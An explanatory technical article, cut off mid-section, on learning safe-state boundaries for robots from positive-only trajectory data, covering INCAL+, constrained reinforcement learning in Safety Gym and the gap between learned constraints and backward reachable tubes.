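# Learning safe-state boundaries for agents from positive-only trajectory data

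## What the task is and the terms it uses

Learning safe-state boundaries from positive-only data is a machine learning task. An algorithm receives a record of the states an agent has visited, all presumed safe, and must produce a rule that is true in safe states and false in unsafe ones. The record contains no examples of unsafe states, so the algorithm must infer the boundary from the visited states alone.

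*Learning Weighted Model Integration Distributions* (Morettin, Kolb and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called INCAL+, which represents the rule as a logical formula built from linear inequalities. *Learning Constraints in Robot Trajectories* (Tortoioli, 2022), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, applied the method to the movements of a simulated robot.

### A robot on a square floor

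As an example, a robot small enough to treat as a point moves on a square floor whose coordinates x and y both run from 0 to 3. The square in the middle, where x and y both lie between 1 and 2, is a *hazard*, a region the robot should avoid. A hazard need not be solid. In Tortoioli's simulations, the robot can drive across one but receives a penalty. Her smallest floor was the same size as this one and had three hazards, each 0.6 units across.

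A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. Tortoioli kept only the robot's position, so a state here is a pair (x, y) that leaves out heading, speed and sensor readings. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on its current state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the agent passes through as it follows its policy from a starting point to the end of an episode.

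In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, using a reward that the environment returns for progress towards a goal. In the constrained version, the environment also returns a second number, the *cost signal*, when the agent enters a hazard. Tortoioli's cost for one hazard is H × (s − d), where d is the robot's distance from the hazard's centre, s is half the hazard's side, and H is a multiplier she set to 100. The cost is zero beyond distance s. A robot 0.1 units from the centre of a hazard 0.6 units across therefore receives a cost of 100 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 20 for that step, while a robot that barely enters the hazard receives a cost close to zero.

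The formal name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and one or more cost functions. Authors disagree about what the constraint should demand. Tortoioli looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit z:

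E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ z

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, c is the cost, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead requires that c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step with probability one. This stricter requirement rules out the occasional contact with a hazard that Tortoioli's requirement allows.

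The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the safety requirement, whether or not the agent visits it. On the example floor, it is everything outside the middle square, or eight of the nine square units. The *support* of a data distribution is the region where the distribution can produce points, here the states in which an observer could ever find the agent. The two regions can differ. If no goal ever appears in a corner of the floor, the robot may never go there, and the corner is then in the safe set but not in the support. *Positive-only data* are training data containing only states assumed to be safe. INCAL+ estimates the support from such data, so reading its output as a safety boundary requires the further assumption that the support and the safe set are nearly the same.

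### Why the unsafe examples are missing

If labelled unsafe states were available, the task would be ordinary classification. The usual reason they are missing is that collecting them does harm. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, which is about learning rules for sequences of events, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where a negative example can mean an injured patient or a struck pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about robots. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) cite their method's ability to learn without constraint-violating behaviour as an advantage for safety-critical robotics.

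The data also often come from experts, who demonstrate the task done properly. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start with trajectories that carry out a task safely. They can observe the rewards but don't know the constraints or the costs.

Researchers disagree about how scarce negative examples are. In *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers*, Kolb, Teso and colleagues (2018) presented INCAL, the algorithm that INCAL+ extends, which needs both positive and negative examples. They write that one can readily extract both from an existing system by treating it as a black box, whereas Roy and colleagues write that a black box yields only positive examples. The disagreement is about what access one has to the system. Negative examples are easy to get if one can give the system a configuration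 and get back a verdict. If one can only observe what the system does, as with a log of a robot's past movements, all the examples are positive because the system only does things it can do.

Tortoioli's case is slightly unusual because unsafe examples did exist. Her simulator returned a cost whenever the robot entered a hazard, and she discarded the trajectories that contained these examples before learning the formula. Her thesis is best read as a trial for settings with no cost signal, although she knew where the hazards were and could check the formula against them, which she could not do in a real deployment.

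### What a readable formula is good for

A neural network can also separate safe states from unsafe ones, and Zhang and colleagues use one to represent the unknown constraint. The reason to learn a formula instead is what people can do with it afterwards.

One advantage of writing the boundary as a logical formula is that people can read it. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) complains that safe-robot methods often encode their constraints in opaque functions that are hard to interpret and tied to specific tasks. *Learning Constraints from Examples* (De Raedt, Passerini and Teso, 2018), a survey of the field, also lists interpretable models among the attractions of logical approaches. Formulas become harder to read as hazards are added. The formula for one hazard is short, but ten square hazards can take forty inequalities, which few people will check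 by eye.

A program can check them, however. A *satisfiability solver* takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist, and Kolb and colleagues point out that INCAL's output can go straight into one. To check that a learned formula admits no point in a small patch at the centre of the hazard, a user adds the condition "and the point lies in this patch" and runs the solver. If no solution exists, every point in the patch fails the formula. Sampling could not establish this, because the patch contains infinitely many points. De Raedt and colleagues mention another use, filling in missing values. For example, given y = 1.5, the correct formula for the example floor allows x to be anywhere from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3. All such proofs are about the formula, so if it has the hazard in the wrong place, the conclusions about the floor will be wrong too.

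Tortoioli also used the formula to train a second agent, subtracting a penalty from its reward at each step. Her program checked 32 points on two circles around the robot, and the penalty was proportional to the share of points that did not satisfy the formula. The second agent therefore lost reward as it approached a predicted hazard, whereas the original cost signal began only once the robot was inside a real hazard.

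### One hazard, one clause

A *linear inequality* compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in x ≤ 1 or 2x + y ≤ 5. On a floor, the points that satisfy it form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a straight line. The line runs parallel to a wall if the inequality involves only one variable, and slants if it involves both.

A *clause* joins conditions with "or", written ∨, and holds when at least one of its conditions holds. A formula in *conjunctive normal form* joins clauses with "and", written ∧, so every clause has to hold. Kolb and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner:

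(extended ∨ distance ≤ 15) ∧ (battery − 0.01 · distance ≥ 0.1)

The cleaner must be in extended mode or within 15 metres of its base, and its battery charge, less one percentage point for each metre of distance, must be at least 10%. A cleaner in extended mode, 12 metres from its base, with its battery at 20%, satisfies the range clause but breaks the charge clause, because 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08, which is below 0.1. A formula like this, which combines a true/false variable (extended) with inequalities over real numbers, is called an *SMT(LRA) formula*, short for satisfiability modulo theories and linear real arithmetic.

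On the example floor, the robot is inside the hazard [1,2] × [1,2] when four things are true at once: x > 1, x < 2, y > 1 and y < 2. It is outside as soon as any one of them is false. So the rule for avoiding the hazard is a single clause:

x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 2 ∨ y ≤ 1 ∨ y ≥ 2

The point (0.5, 1.5) satisfies the clause, since x ≤ 1. The point (1.5, 1.5) fails all four conditions and so fails the clause. Points exactly on the hazard's edge count as safe, but this doesn't matter because an edge has no area. The conditions are joined by "or" because a point is outside the box if it meets any one of them. Staying inside a box requires "and", written as four clauses of one inequality each.

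A second hazard adds a second clause, joined to the first by ∧, because the robot must avoid both. Two numbers measure a formula's complexity: the number of clauses, k, and the number of distinct half-spaces, h. One square hazard needs k = 1 and h = 4. For a floor with ten hazards, Tortoioli gives a target of k = 10 and h = 40, though hazards whose edges line up could share some inequalities.

### Two useless answers that fit the data

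Suppose the robot has recorded 500 positions, none of them in the middle square. De Raedt and colleagues define constraint learning as the search for a set of constraints that all the positive examples satisfy and none of the negative ones do. With no negative examples, the second condition is met automatically, so the formula "true", which holds everywhere, is a valid solution. It fits all 500 positions but also allows the robot to drive through the hazard.

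At the other extreme is a formula that simply lists the observations:

(x = x₁ ∧ y = y₁) ∨ (x = x₂ ∧ y = y₂) ∨ … ∨ (x = x₅₀₀ ∧ y = y₅₀₀)

This list also fits all 500 positions. It is a valid SMT(LRA) formula, though a very long one, because each equality can be written as a pair of inequalities. It excludes the entire hazard, but it also excludes almost all the rest of the floor, including points very close to where the robot has already been.

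Both formulas and the correct clause fit the 500 positions equally well. In Roy and colleagues' setting, too, choosing the shortest rule gives "true", and choosing the rule that admits the least gives the list. They adopt a compromise from earlier work by Avellaneda and Petrenko, which caps the size of the rule and then looks for a rule within the cap that admits as little as possible. INCAL+ also keeps the formula small, but requires it to exclude anything farther than a set distance from every observed state. The user has to supply that distance or search for it. In both cases the designer chooses the tie-breaker. Someone who knows the floor might have good reasons for the choice, but those reasons are not in the recorded data.

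### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is an unsafe state that satisfies the formula, and a *false alarm* is a safe state that does not. On the example floor, the formula "true" misses the entire hazard, one square unit, and raises no false alarms. The list of observed points has no misses but raises false alarms over essentially all eight square units of safe floor. Real errors are usually smaller. If a learner outputs x ≤ 1.2 instead of x ≤ 1, a strip of 0.2 square units inside the hazard becomes a miss. If it outputs x ≤ 0.8, a strip of the same area outside the hazard becomes a false alarm.

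A miss can send the robot into a hazard, while a false alarm closes off floor that the robot could have used, which may include the only route to the goal.

The more familiar terms, false positive and false negative, are confusing here because "positive" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In Tortoioli's thesis it means safe. Her false positive is area that the formula accepts but that lies outside the boxes drawn around observed safe points, so it estimates the misses. Her false negative is an observed safe point that the formula rejects, which is a false alarm. An engineer who thinks of detecting a hazard as the positive result will read both terms backwards. Qiu and colleagues use the same terms for errors in a recovered obstacle set, where it is natural to read "positive" as obstacle.

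### From constraint learning to robot trajectories

Learning logical rules from positive examples alone goes back at least to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on what is learnable. As De Raedt and colleagues describe it, his algorithm lists every possible clause up to a fixed length over a set of true/false variables, then deletes each clause that a positive example violates. The remaining clauses form the learned theory, which converges to the correct one if the data is noise-free. The algorithm avoids the two useless answers because it starts from a finite set of clauses and keeps the strictest theory they allow.

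This method fails with real numbers because nobody can enumerate all the lines on a floor. Enumerating them wouldn't help anyway. Each point the robot has not visited lies inside some small rectangle that contains no visited points. If we started with every clause of four inequalities, the clause that excludes this rectangle would survive every deletion. Together, the surviving clauses would reject every unvisited point, which gives us the useless list of visited points again.

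In 2018, Kolb and colleagues published INCAL, to their knowledge the first working method that learns the logical structure and the linear inequalities of such formulas together. INCAL gives labelled examples to an SMT solver, which finds coefficients for the inequalities, instead of enumerating candidates, and arranges the inequalities into clauses so that the formula classifies every example correctly. The learned formulas reached an average accuracy of 0.997 on 13 benchmark problems, each with 1,000 examples from both sides of the boundary.

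INCAL+ removed the need for unsafe examples in 2020, in work that had little to do with robots. Morettin and colleagues wanted to estimate probability distributions over mixtures of true/false and numerical variables, which required finding each distribution's support, the region outside which the probability is zero. Safety was one motive, because a model with an accurate support cannot generate harmful configurations. They tested the method on synthetic distributions and 18 standard datasets.

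Two years later, Tortoioli applied the algorithm to trajectories, with De Raedt as a co-supervisor. Morettin and colleagues state their learning problem for samples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In a trajectory, however, each position is one step from the last, and the positions a trained agent visits depend on its policy.

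## What the visited states of a trained agent record

The positions a robot visits depend on its training. Tortoioli used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing whether agents can learn a task without doing damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it returns reward and cost as separate numbers because a designer who combines them must guess how heavily to penalise danger. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

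### Training the first agent

Tortoioli used the simplest robot in the simulator, called Point, which has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Its range sensors detect the goal and the hazards. In the task, called Goal, the robot drives to a circle with a radius of 0.3 units, and a new circle appears elsewhere as soon as it arrives. The robot earns one point per goal, plus one point for every unit it moves closer to the goal.

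Safety Gym's standard environments rearrange the hazards at the start of every episode so that agents must learn general skills. Tortoioli instead kept the hazards fixed and varied the robot's starting position and the goals. Her method requires fixed hazards because a map of visited positions would mean little if the hazards moved.

She trained the agent with an algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, improves a policy in small steps. The Lagrangian part brings in the cost limit through an adjustable weight λ, the *multiplier*:

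max over φ, min over λ ≥ 0, of f(φ) − λ g(φ)

Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, f is the expected reward, and g is the expected cost minus the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and λ is 0.2. A risky policy with a reward of 16 and a cost of 9 scores 16 − 0.2 × 4 = 15.2. A safe policy with a reward of 14 and a cost of 4 scores 14 + 0.2 × 1 = 14.2, so the algorithm favors the risky one. Because that policy's cost is 4 over the limit, the algorithm then raises λ. If it adds a tenth of the excess, λ becomes 0.6, the scores become 13.6 and 14.6, and the safe policy now scores higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

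The careful policy's cost is 1 below the limit, so λ drops by 0.1 at each update, and after three updates the reckless policy scores higher again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this kind of oscillation as a cause of constraint violations during training. They reduced it by making the multiplier also respond to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports better constraint satisfaction and a shorter lag with another update rule. Tortoioli used the basic update rule, and the costs of her first agents oscillated, sometimes exceeding the limit even at the end of training.

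Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Tortoioli tried cost limits of 25, 10 and 5 per episode and chose 5, which gave the safest behaviour while keeping the reward high. With her cost multiplier of 100, a single step 0.05 units inside a hazard's edge adds 5 to the episode's cost. An agent can therefore stay within the limit and still briefly enter a hazard in every episode.

Safer training can also mean that the agent does less. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms across 18 environments. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the safety-cost limit by 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO did, but earned only 24% as much reward. Tortoioli wanted an agent that failed as little as possible, so choosing safer training made sense for her. But an agent that gives up reward to stay safe may also visit less of the floor.

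### From test episodes to positive examples

After training, Tortoioli ran each agent for 500 test episodes of 1,000 steps and stored every fifth position, or 100,000 positions per agent. She then kept only the episodes with a total cost of zero.

She trained nine first agents, three on each of her three types of floor. Subtracting the improvements she reports for their successors gives the first agents' results. Their average test cost ranged from 3.7 to 8.6 per episode, and five of the nine exceeded the limit of 5. Depending on the agent, 56% to 77% of episodes were free of violations, so the filter discarded roughly 110 to 220 of each agent's 500 episodes.

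The input to INCAL+ was positive-only, but Tortoioli used the cost signal to produce it, first to train the agent and then to filter its episodes. An engineer without a cost signal would need another source of safe trajectories. Tortoioli suggests human demonstrations, which might also cover the floor more evenly.

The filter discards all 200 stored positions from an episode, including those on safe floor, if the robot spends a single step inside a hazard. The robot is probably most likely to enter a hazard in episodes where it passes close to one. If so, the filter disproportionately removes safe positions near hazards, where the learner most needs them to place the boundary. The simulator returned a cost at every step, so Tortoioli could have removed only the steps inside hazards.

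### Safe floor that the robot does not use

An empty patch in the filtered data may be a hazard or safe floor outside the support, such as a corner. Tortoioli writes that the agent probably follows circular paths, which would leave few recorded positions in the corners, and the learner could then misclassify the corners as hazards.

The reward also gives the robot little reason to go there. The robot earns its point when it reaches the edge of the goal circle, 0.3 units from the centre, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Even if the goal is close to a corner, the robot can turn back before reaching the walls. The robot may also stay out of a narrow safe gap between two hazards, because a small steering error there incurs a large penalty and a longer route can be the better policy.

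Running a longer test will eventually add data on places the robot rarely visits, such as a corner its policy reaches once in 100,000 steps, but it can't add data on places the policy never reaches.

### States from which failure is certain

The third reason for an empty patch is that the agent could be there without having failed yet, but could no longer avoid failing.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. It cannot steer away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 400 / 10 = 40 metres. The car is still undamaged 30 metres from the wall, but it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even with full braking. The records of a driver who never crashes will therefore never contain the state "30 metres away at 20 metres per second".

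In control theory, the *failure set* consists of the states in which the crash has already happened. The *backward reachable tube* is the failure set together with every state from which the crash is unavoidable. For this car, the tube contains every state in which the square of the speed is more than ten times the distance to the wall. However, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses "backward reachable set" to mean nearly the opposite, the states from which a controller can still keep the system safe.

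Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, asked whether safe demonstrations reveal the failure set or the backward reachable tube. They studied *inverse constraint learning*, in which an algorithm infers a hidden constraint from an expert's safe trajectories and a known reward. They first showed that an expert told to avoid the failure set and an expert told to avoid the whole tube have the same best policies. Avoiding the tube prevents failure because the tube contains the failure set, and a policy that never fails must also stay out of the tube because entering it leads to failure.

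Since the best policies are the same, the demonstrations are too. No method can use demonstrations to distinguish two constraints that produce identical ones, so this also applies to INCAL+, which Qadri and colleagues did not study. They prove that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning recovers exactly the tube. The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, which they concede is hard to guarantee in practice.

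Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars avoiding a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. Both cars had a forward speed of 0.6, which the driver could adjust by up to 1.5 in the agile car and 0.7 in the other. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could back away at 0.9, faster than any push, but the other could back away at only 0.1. The agile car's tube was therefore almost the same as the obstacle, and the other car's was larger. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver had computed separately. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference between the tube and the obstacle because they mostly worked with agile systems.

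The difference matters when somebody reuses a constraint on another machine. A lorry that brakes half as hard as the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A constraint learned from the lorry would forbid the car from travelling at that speed 60 metres from the wall, although the car could stop with 20 metres to spare. Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint to be too cautious when it is transferred from a moderately agile machine to a clumsier one. Their own assumptions seem to rule this out. Whenever the lorry can stop in time, so could the car, including at every moment while the lorry is braking. The lorry can therefore obey the car's constraint without giving up any state from which it could have stopped.

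Tortoioli's states contain only positions. A careful driver passes the 30-metre mark, perhaps at 10 metres per second, so a record of positions shows that place as visited, and most of the tube disappears from the record. The learned formula may then accept a point just outside a hazard even when the robot is heading into the hazard too fast to stop.

*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) defines the tube for a fixed policy as the states from which that policy reaches a given target set, such as a hazard. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the hazard is 45 metres away, this driver will crash, although a driver who brakes harder could stop, and a filter like Tortoioli's will discard the episode. The filtered data can therefore lack states that were too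 difficult for this agent but not for a better one. The main exception is when an episode ends just before the agent reaches the hazard, because the episode still counts as free of violations and its states stay in the data.

### Unsafe states among the positives

The opposite error occurs when an imperfect agent enters a hazard and its position goes into the data as a safe example. Without the filter, 23% to 44% of each first agent's episodes would have included at least one step in a hazard. These points do disproportionate harm because INCAL+ treats everything within a set distance of a recorded position as safe.

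Some unsafe positions may have passed the filter anyway. Safety Gym's hazards are circles by default, according to Ray and colleagues, whereas Tortoioli describes hers as squares. Her cost, however, depends on the distance to the hazard's centre and falls to zero at half the side length. If that is the straight-line distance, the simulator assigned a cost only inside the largest circle that fits in the square. In a hazard 0.6 units across, a robot 0.25 units to the right of the centre and 0.25 units above it is inside the square but about 0.35 units from the centre, so its cost is zero. The four corners outside the circle make up 21% of the square, and a robot could cut across them and still finish with a cost of zero.

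Filtering can also hide how risky the demonstrator was. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) simulated an agent crossing an 8 × 8 grid, with a 20% chance of moving at random at each step. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They gave a learning algorithm 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The algorithm inferred a reward that was high at the goal but hardly distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours, and the resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

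### Reward models that never met the trap

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure with *reward models*, neural networks that predict how a person would rate an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, an agent moved around a unit square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it started at the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap. A simulated user labelled its moves as good, neutral or unsafe.

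Reddy and colleagues then started the agent from the upper right, where it had to get around the trap. The reward models trained on ordinary trajectories recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. These models had learned to reward moving up and to the right, past the goal, although that direction led towards the trap. The user could label a state unsafe at any time, but the agent rarely produced an unsafe state to label. When the researchers instead generated hypothetical movements for the user to label, including some inside the trap, the model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap.

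They designed the test to expose this weakness, so the 75% is not an estimate of how often such agents fail elsewhere. INCAL+ would also make a different mistake, because it is designed to exclude positions far from the recorded ones, whereas the reward models rated unfamiliar positions as good. Given the same training trajectories, it would probably reject the trap, but also the safe floor around it, including the point where the second agent started.

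A more recent method, by Qadri and colleagues, also treats states the expert never visited as unsafe. They attribute the errors in their learned constraints to parts of the state space that their roughly 200 demonstrations barely covered. Adding more demonstrations took a lot of computation, because the method trains a new reinforcement learning agent for every pair of start and goal positions.

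## Learning a formula that encloses the visited states

INCAL+ keeps INCAL's way of finding a formula and creates the missing unsafe examples itself, by picking points far from every visited position.

### How a solver finds a formula

A satisfiability solver normally takes a formula and looks for values of x and y that make it true. In *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers*, Kolb and colleagues instead give the solver the positions as fixed numbers and have it look for the formula.

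The user first allows at most k clauses and h inequalities. On a floor, inequality j has the form aⱼx + bⱼy ≤ cⱼ, and the solver chooses the three numbers aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ. It also chooses where each inequality goes. The true/false variable z(i, j) records whether clause i contains inequality j, and n(i, j) records whether clause i contains its negation. For each example e, at position (xₑ, yₑ), three constraints connect these choices to the example's label:

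s(e, j) ⇔ aⱼxₑ + bⱼyₑ ≤ cⱼ

t(e, i) ⇔ for at least one j, (z(i, j) ∧ s(e, j)) ∨ (n(i, j) ∧ ¬s(e, j))

safe(e) ⇔ t(e, 1) ∧ … ∧ t(e, k)

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ¬ means "not". The first constraint makes s(e, j) true when the example satisfies inequality j. The second makes t(e, i) true when the example satisfies at least one condition in clause i. The third requires a safe example to satisfy every clause and an unsafe one to fail at least one. True/false variables, such as the vacuum cleaner's extended mode, have their own placement variables.

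Suppose k = 1 and the point (1.5, 1.5) is unsafe. The single clause must be false there, so if it contains inequality 1, the solver must choose a₁, b₁ and c₁ so that 1.5a₁ + 1.5b₁ > c₁. This condition is linear because only these three numbers are unknown. The whole learning problem is therefore an SMT(LRA) formula, which any standard solver for that logic can take as input.

That formula grows quickly with the number of hazards. For one square hazard (k = 1, h = 4), the solver has 12 unknown numbers, 8 placement variables, and 5 true/false variables per example. For ten hazards (k = 10, h = 40), it has 120 unknown numbers, 800 placement variables, and 50 true/false variables per example.

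The solver stops at the first formula that fits all the examples rather than searching for the best one. Kolb and colleagues chose this approach because finding any solution is usually faster than finding the optimal one. It works only if all the labels are correct, since a single wrong label can rule out every formula of the right size. When many formulas of the same size fit, which one the solver returns depends on its internal workings.

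### Starting from a few examples

INCAL gives the solver a small active set of examples instead of the whole dataset. It finds a formula that fits these examples and checks it against the rest. It then adds some of the examples the formula gets wrong to the active set and runs the solver again. Each round adds at least one example, so the process ends with either a formula that fits everything or a proof that no formula within the limits does.

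Most examples never reach the solver, because any reasonable formula correctly classifies the ones far from the boundary. With 10,000 examples, INCAL used 120 on average. With 1,000 examples, Kolb and colleagues found that INCAL was 5.6 times faster than giving the solver every example at once, and equally accurate. With 2,500 examples, the all-at-once version ran out of time on 23 of 100 problems.

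If the user doesn't know k and h, INCAL tries pairs in order of increasing k + h, starting with small values, until one works. The solver can usually quickly reject a pair that is too small, which limits the time spent on failed attempts. In one test, the final pair accounted for 53% of the total time on average.

Adding clauses increased the running time much more than adding inequalities did. Raising h from 3 to 10 lengthened it only moderately, but with more than four clauses most problems reached the 200-second limit. A floor with ten separate hazards needs ten clauses. The tests also had the advantage of real unsafe examples.

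INCAL can also learn formulas in the opposite arrangement, *disjunctive normal form*, in which groups of "and" conditions are joined by "or". This form suits a safe region made of a few separate pieces but works poorly for a floor with many holes. Expanding ten clauses of four inequalities each into this form gives 4¹⁰ groups, about a million, before any simplification.

### Making up the unsafe examples

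INCAL+ is based on the assumption that positions close to a visited one are safe. The user chooses a threshold θ, and the algorithm draws a box around each visited position, extending θ in every direction. The *box union* Bθ is all the floor these boxes cover. Morettin and colleagues assume that θ can be chosen so that Bθ covers the true support and little else.

The boxes are square because INCAL+ measures the distance between two positions as the larger of their differences in x and in y. For example, (1, 1) and (1.3, 1.1) are 0.3 apart. Two states with different true/false values are infinitely far apart, so a visit in extended mode gives no information about the same place in normal mode.

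The learning problem is then to find the smallest formula χ that accepts every visited position and rejects everything outside the boxes:

minimise k + h

subject to: χ is true at every visited position

and χ is false at every point outside Bθ

These conditions do not constrain the unvisited points inside the boxes. The formula's boundary may lie anywhere between a visited position and the edge of Bθ, and the solver has no criterion for choosing one place over another.

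The last condition covers infinitely many points, so the algorithm cannot list them as examples. Instead it proposes a formula and has the solver look for a counterexample, a point (x, y) that satisfies

χ(x, y) ∧ d(p₁, (x, y)) > θ ∧ … ∧ d(pₛ, (x, y)) > θ

where p₁ to pₛ are the visited positions and d is the distance just described. Such a point satisfies the formula although it lies outside every box. INCAL+ labels it unsafe and adds it to the active set. Morettin (2020), in *Learning and Reasoning in Hybrid Structured Spaces*, his doctoral thesis, at one point describes this step as a search among points that the formula rejects. That must be a slip, since the query he prints below it is the one given here.

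For fixed θ, k and h, the procedure is:

```
active ← a few visited positions, labelled safe
repeat:
    χ ← a formula within (k, h) that fits every active point
    if no such χ exists: stop and report failure
    wrong ← visited positions that χ rejects
    if wrong is empty:
        wrong ← a point outside Bθ that χ accepts, labelled unsafe
    if wrong is still empty: return χ
    add some of wrong to active
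```

An outer loop raises k and h after each failure. When the procedure returns a formula, the solver has proved that every point the formula accepts lies inside the boxes. But the boxes can overlap a hazard, so an accepted point may still be unsafe.

### A small run by hand

On the 3 × 3 floor with its hazard in the middle square, the robot might have visited the centres of the eight outer squares: (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (2.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (2.5, 1.5), (0.5, 2.5), (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5). With θ = 0.6, the boxes cover the whole floor except the central square where x and y are both between 1.1 and 1.9. The formula must reject that square and accept the eight visited positions.

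A single clause rejects the points at which all its inequalities fail at once. The more inequalities it has, the more tightly it can enclose the hazard. Each clause below rejects the entire hazard:

| Half-spaces | Example clause | Shape rejected | Floor rejected (square units) | Visited positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y ≤ 1 | everything above a line | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | y ≤ 1 ∨ y ≥ 2 | a strip | 3 | 2 |
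| 3 | y ≤ 1 ∨ y ≥ x + 1 ∨ y ≥ 4 − x | a triangle | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4 | x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 2 ∨ y ≤ 1 ∨ y ≥ 2 | the hazard itself | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with k = 1 and h = 1, and with (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) as the active points. The solver might return y ≤ 1. Five visited positions violate this formula, and the algorithm adds one of them, (1.5, 2.5), to the active points. The solver now returns something like y ≤ 3, which is true on the whole floor. All eight visited positions satisfy it, so the algorithm looks for an accepted point outside the boxes, finds (1.5, 1.5), and labels it unsafe. No straight line can separate this point from both (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 2.5), because it lies halfway between them. The solver therefore reports that no formula exists, and the algorithm raises h to 2.

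To keep the example short, suppose the algorithm keeps its active points. The strip y ≤ 1 ∨ y ≥ 2 fits them but rejects (0.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5), so those go in too. The solver can then tilt the strip:

2x + y ≤ 3.5 ∨ 2x + y ≥ 5.5

This formula accepts all eight positions and rejects (1.5, 1.5), where 2x + y is 4.5. However, the tilted strip it rejects does not cover two corners of the uncovered square. At (1.15, 1.15), near one of those corners, 2x + y is 3.45, so the formula accepts a point outside the boxes. The algorithm labels that point unsafe, and in later rounds it also labels points near the other three corners unsafe. A half-space that avoids all four points can contain at most three of the visited positions. Two half-spaces can therefore accept at most six of the eight, so the solver again reports failure.

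With h = 3, the solver can return the triangle from the table. It accepts all eight positions, three of which lie on its edges. It also rejects the whole uncovered square, so the search finds no counterexample and INCAL+ stops. The formula has no misses, but it raises false alarms over 1.25 square units of safe floor, more than the area of the hazard.

The preference for small formulas, which is meant to prevent overfitting, causes the error here. The correct clause was available, but its k + h is 5, while the triangle's is 4. Any triangle that contains a square has at least twice the square's area, so enclosing a square hazard in a triangle also excludes at least as much safe floor as the hazard occupies. Only more visited positions close to the hazard would rule the triangles out.

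### Choosing θ

The result depends heavily on θ. At θ = 1 the eight boxes cover the whole floor, including the hazard, and the formula "true" becomes a valid answer. At θ = 0.4 the boxes no longer touch, and the formula must reject the 0.2-unit-wide corridors between them and the 0.1-unit-wide margins along the walls, even though these areas are safe. A formula that cuts out each corridor and margin separately, along with the middle, needs 9 clauses and 12 half-spaces.

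Any formula that is valid for one θ is also valid for any larger θ, because larger boxes leave less floor that the formula must reject. Smaller values of θ therefore make the problem harder, and the solver may run out of time.

Morettin and colleagues set θ to a multiple m of the average distance from each data point to its nearest neighbour. They aim to find the smallest m for which INCAL+ finishes within a time budget. However, they write that m should be raised after a success and lowered after a timeout, which would loosen the boxes when INCAL+ finishes in time and make the problem harder when it doesn't. Morettin repeats this instruction word for word in his thesis, but it is probably a mistake in the description because it contradicts the stated aim. Anyone reproducing the 2020 results would need to check the published code to see which rule the experiments used.

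Tortoioli does the opposite, which makes sense. She starts with a multiplier of 1.5 and halves it after a success. If 0.75 then fails, she tries 1.125, halfway back to 1.5. If that succeeds, she tries 0.9375, halfway between 0.75 and 1.125. She allows ten steps of 1,000 seconds each. Each success produces a candidate formula with its own θ, and she chooses among the candidates using a validation set of further visited positions. Morettin and colleagues also use held-out data for this, because the tightest formula isn't necessarily the best.

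### What Tortoioli changed

Her other changes make the algorithm finish more often, but they also weaken what a finished run establishes.

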